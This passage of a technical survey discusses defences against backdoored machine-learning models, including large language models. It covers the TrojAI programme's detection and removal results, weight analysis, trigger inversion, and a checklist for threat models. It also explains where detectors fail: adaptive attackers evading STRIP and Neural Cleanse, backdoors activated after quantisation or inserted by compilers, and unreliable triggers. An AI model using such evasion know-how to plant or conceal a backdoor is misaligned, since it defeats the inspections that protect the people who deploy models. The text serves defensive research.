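Training data appears only in the row for data collection, because a defender can inspect poisoned examples only if they have them, and a malicious trainer or publisher has no reason to share theirs. Even a defender who has the dataset may not find poisoned examples in it. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code-poisoning attack, the victim's dataset is clean because the triggered examples exist only during training.

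A defence may still be possible where a cell is blank. A team that has trained on a poisoned dataset also has the finished model and could scan or prune it. Gao and colleagues themselves say that model inspection suits attacks from various surfaces.

Against post-deployment attacks, the survey lists only online inspection, since a check before deployment can't find later changes. The same reasoning applies to attacks that appeared after the survey. A scan of a full-precision model may miss a backdoor that activates only after quantisation, and no scan of the original weights can find one that a malicious compiler adds later. The defender should therefore inspect the version that will actually run. However, online inspection delays each answer, which matters in a self-driving car, and STRIP, one such method, works poorly against triggers that affect only certain classes.

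The outsourcing row is the most optimistic about what the defender can do. A customer usually pays somebody else to train a model because they lack the expertise or computing power, and many inspection methods require both. One method trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks so that another network can learn to tell them apart. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign images to each class, can take several days on some models. It also needs reference models to decide how small a pattern is suspicious. STRIP is more realistic for these customers because Gao and colleagues rate its computing requirements as low and say it needs no machine-learning expertise.

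### Reusing a defence against a weaker attacker

Li and colleagues describe three scenarios, in which the attacker is first a dataset supplier, then a training platform, then a model publisher. They say that a defence designed for a later scenario could also be used in an earlier one. A defender who downloads a finished model controls the least, so a defence that works with so little access should also be available to a defender who controls more. For example, blurring every image before it reaches the model requires control only of the inference pipeline, which the defender has in all three scenarios.

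A defender with more control over training doesn't always have the clean data that a defender with less control has. A customer of a training platform still has the clean dataset they sent, and Li and colleagues suggest using some clean data to fine-tune the returned model. Somebody who has downloaded a poisoned dataset controls the whole training process but may not have any examples they can trust. Gao and colleagues note a similar problem with SCAn, a method for finding poisoned training data that requires a small set of clean examples.

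Access also varies within a scenario. A customer who reaches a model only through an API can filter its inputs but can't fine-tune it. The server in federated learning doesn't fit any of these levels of access. It combines the participants' updates but may have no data for testing, and Gao and colleagues found only one suitable defence that works without such data. That defence reconstructs training data, which partly defeats the purpose of keeping the participants' data private.

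Even when a defender can use a method, it may not work as well against a weaker attacker. An experiment in the TrojAI programme gives some evidence of this. In its main test on large language models, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors achieved a perfect score, rating every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one. When Reese and colleagues tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier test on smaller question-answering models, less reliable triggers made little difference.

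The experiment varied the trigger's reliability, not the attacker's access, so it is only indirect evidence against the claim. But the two are related, since Gao and colleagues rate attack success as very high for outsourcing and medium for data collection, where the attacker can't adjust the training. A detector that has worked on a malicious trainer's backdoors could therefore miss the less reliable ones planted by a data contributor.

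### What TrojAI tested

TrojAI assumed that a buyer receives a finished model and checks it before use. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors as packaged programs, which NIST ran offline on models withheld from the teams.

Most of the detectors used one of two approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights. It is fast, but it usually requires comparison models known to be clean or backdoored, and it becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. It takes more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful approach.

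They measured detection with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range of the best AUCs across the rounds with reported results for these two approaches. The model counts cover all rounds, including those on removal.

| Type of model | Number of models | Best AUC per round |
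|---|---|---|
| Smaller language models | 6,882 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Malware and network-traffic classifiers | 2,568 | 0.72–0.99 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 1,912 | 1.00 |
| Object detectors | 918 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Large language models | 194 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for large language models is limited evidence, because the test set contained only 12 models and each backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed reply. Reese and colleagues themselves warn that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Microsoft's 2026 scanner, described earlier, also worked best on fixed replies.

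The position of the attacker's reply also mattered when the evaluators tested linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether a backdoor is active. They trained probes on 40 models from the same round, using examples that contained the real trigger, which a defender would rarely have. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.998 if the reply always came straight after the trigger during the model's training, but 0.865 if it could come anywhere after the trigger.

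A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when few models are backdoored. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test of 1,000 models, half backdoored, it would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones. In a repository of 10,000 models with only 10 backdoored, it would raise 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The evaluators tried to make their models accurate and robust to adversarial examples, so that detectors wouldn't mistake ordinary errors for backdoors. Models from a public repository may not be made as carefully.

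How the attacker made the model affected which detector worked best. If the attacker had fine-tuned a well-known public model, a defender could compare its weights with the original's and look for odd changes, which made weight analysis much easier. Models trained from scratch had no such reference, and trigger inversion worked better on them. Gao and colleagues' "pretrained" attack surface includes both kinds of model, so it does not capture this difference.

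Even attacks of the same class can differ in how easy they are to detect. While preparing a round on Android malware classifiers, the evaluators tried an existing detector on several clean-label attacks. Its AUC was 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one method of choosing the trigger.

### Removing the backdoors

TrojAI scored attempts to remove backdoors with a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

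ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts it from 100% to 20% and reduces accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For language models, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, replaces accuracy.

On image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. Another method scored well above 0.9. It corrects the network's activity on each input where necessary, after comparing it with the network's activity on 300 reference images.

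Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time. NIST's template, an example program showing teams how to package submissions, scored 0.45. The scores are so close partly because the first factor in fidelity is set to 1 for clean models, so a method that does nothing gets a perfect score on every clean model.

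### Classes that TrojAI left out

TrojAI assumed that the defender was a buyer with a finished model, which excluded several classes. It paid little attention to finding poisoned examples in a dataset, and its rounds did not cover federated learning or tampering with a model already in use. Reese and colleagues also left out architectural backdoors, arguing that a buyer can fairly easily compare a network's design with the published one. This seems too confident, since only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added backdoor in a study by Langford and colleagues. TrojAI also did not cover audio models, advanced reasoning models, larger frontier models or agents built on language models.

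Another gap concerns attackers who prepare for a particular defence. According to Gao and colleagues, such attackers have evaded activation clustering, STRIP, Neural Cleanse and other defences. Reese and colleagues leave adaptive triggers to future research, so TrojAI's scores mostly measure performance against attackers who don't anticipate the detector. Even without an attacker who prepares for them, many detectors were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and number of epochs, which a malicious trainer can choose.

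Certified defences have a mathematical guarantee that holds even against an attacker who knows the method. But Li and colleagues say these defences generally perform worse in practice than others, because their assumptions usually fail. The two certified defences that Gao and colleagues review assume that the trigger changes the input only slightly, which isn't true of a sticker on a road sign.

### Comparing two detection results

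Deep k-NN, a method for finding poisoned training data, detected more than 99% of the poisoned examples in two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. In TrojAI's round on Android malware, which also used clean-label attacks, a trigger-inversion detector had an AUC of 0.99. These figures can't be compared directly because Deep k-NN detects poisoned examples in a training set, while the TrojAI detector distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones.

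Deep k-NN requires the poisoned dataset, so somebody who downloads a classifier without its training data can't use it. The TrojAI detector needs only the finished model and 120 other models to train on. Their results are hard to compare because Deep k-NN is scored on training examples and the TrojAI detector on models. Deep k-NN's 99% is also a detection rate, which doesn't measure how many clean examples the method flags, whereas an AUC accounts for false alarms but doesn't specify a single detection rate.

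The attackers differ too. One of the attacks on CIFAR-10 was PoisonFrog's feature collision, which has no trigger and so isn't a backdoor attack in Li and colleagues' sense. The Android attacks planted triggers in the permissions and hardware features that an app requests.

Gao and colleagues recommend that papers on attacks and defences state their threat models explicitly. To make results like these comparable, a threat model needs to state:

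- what the attacker changes, at which stage, and whether the victim's own training implants the backdoor
- what the attacker knows about the data, the model and the defence
- how many examples the attacker poisons, out of how many, and whether they can choose the labels
- who supplies the trigger, what counts as the triggered behaviour, and how reliably the trigger causes it
- whether the defender has the training data, the weights or only an API
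- which clean examples and comparison models the defender can trust, and how much computing power they have
- when the defender checks, and whether they check the version that will run
- whether the score counts examples, inputs or models, what share of them were malicious, and how many clean ones the method flagged.
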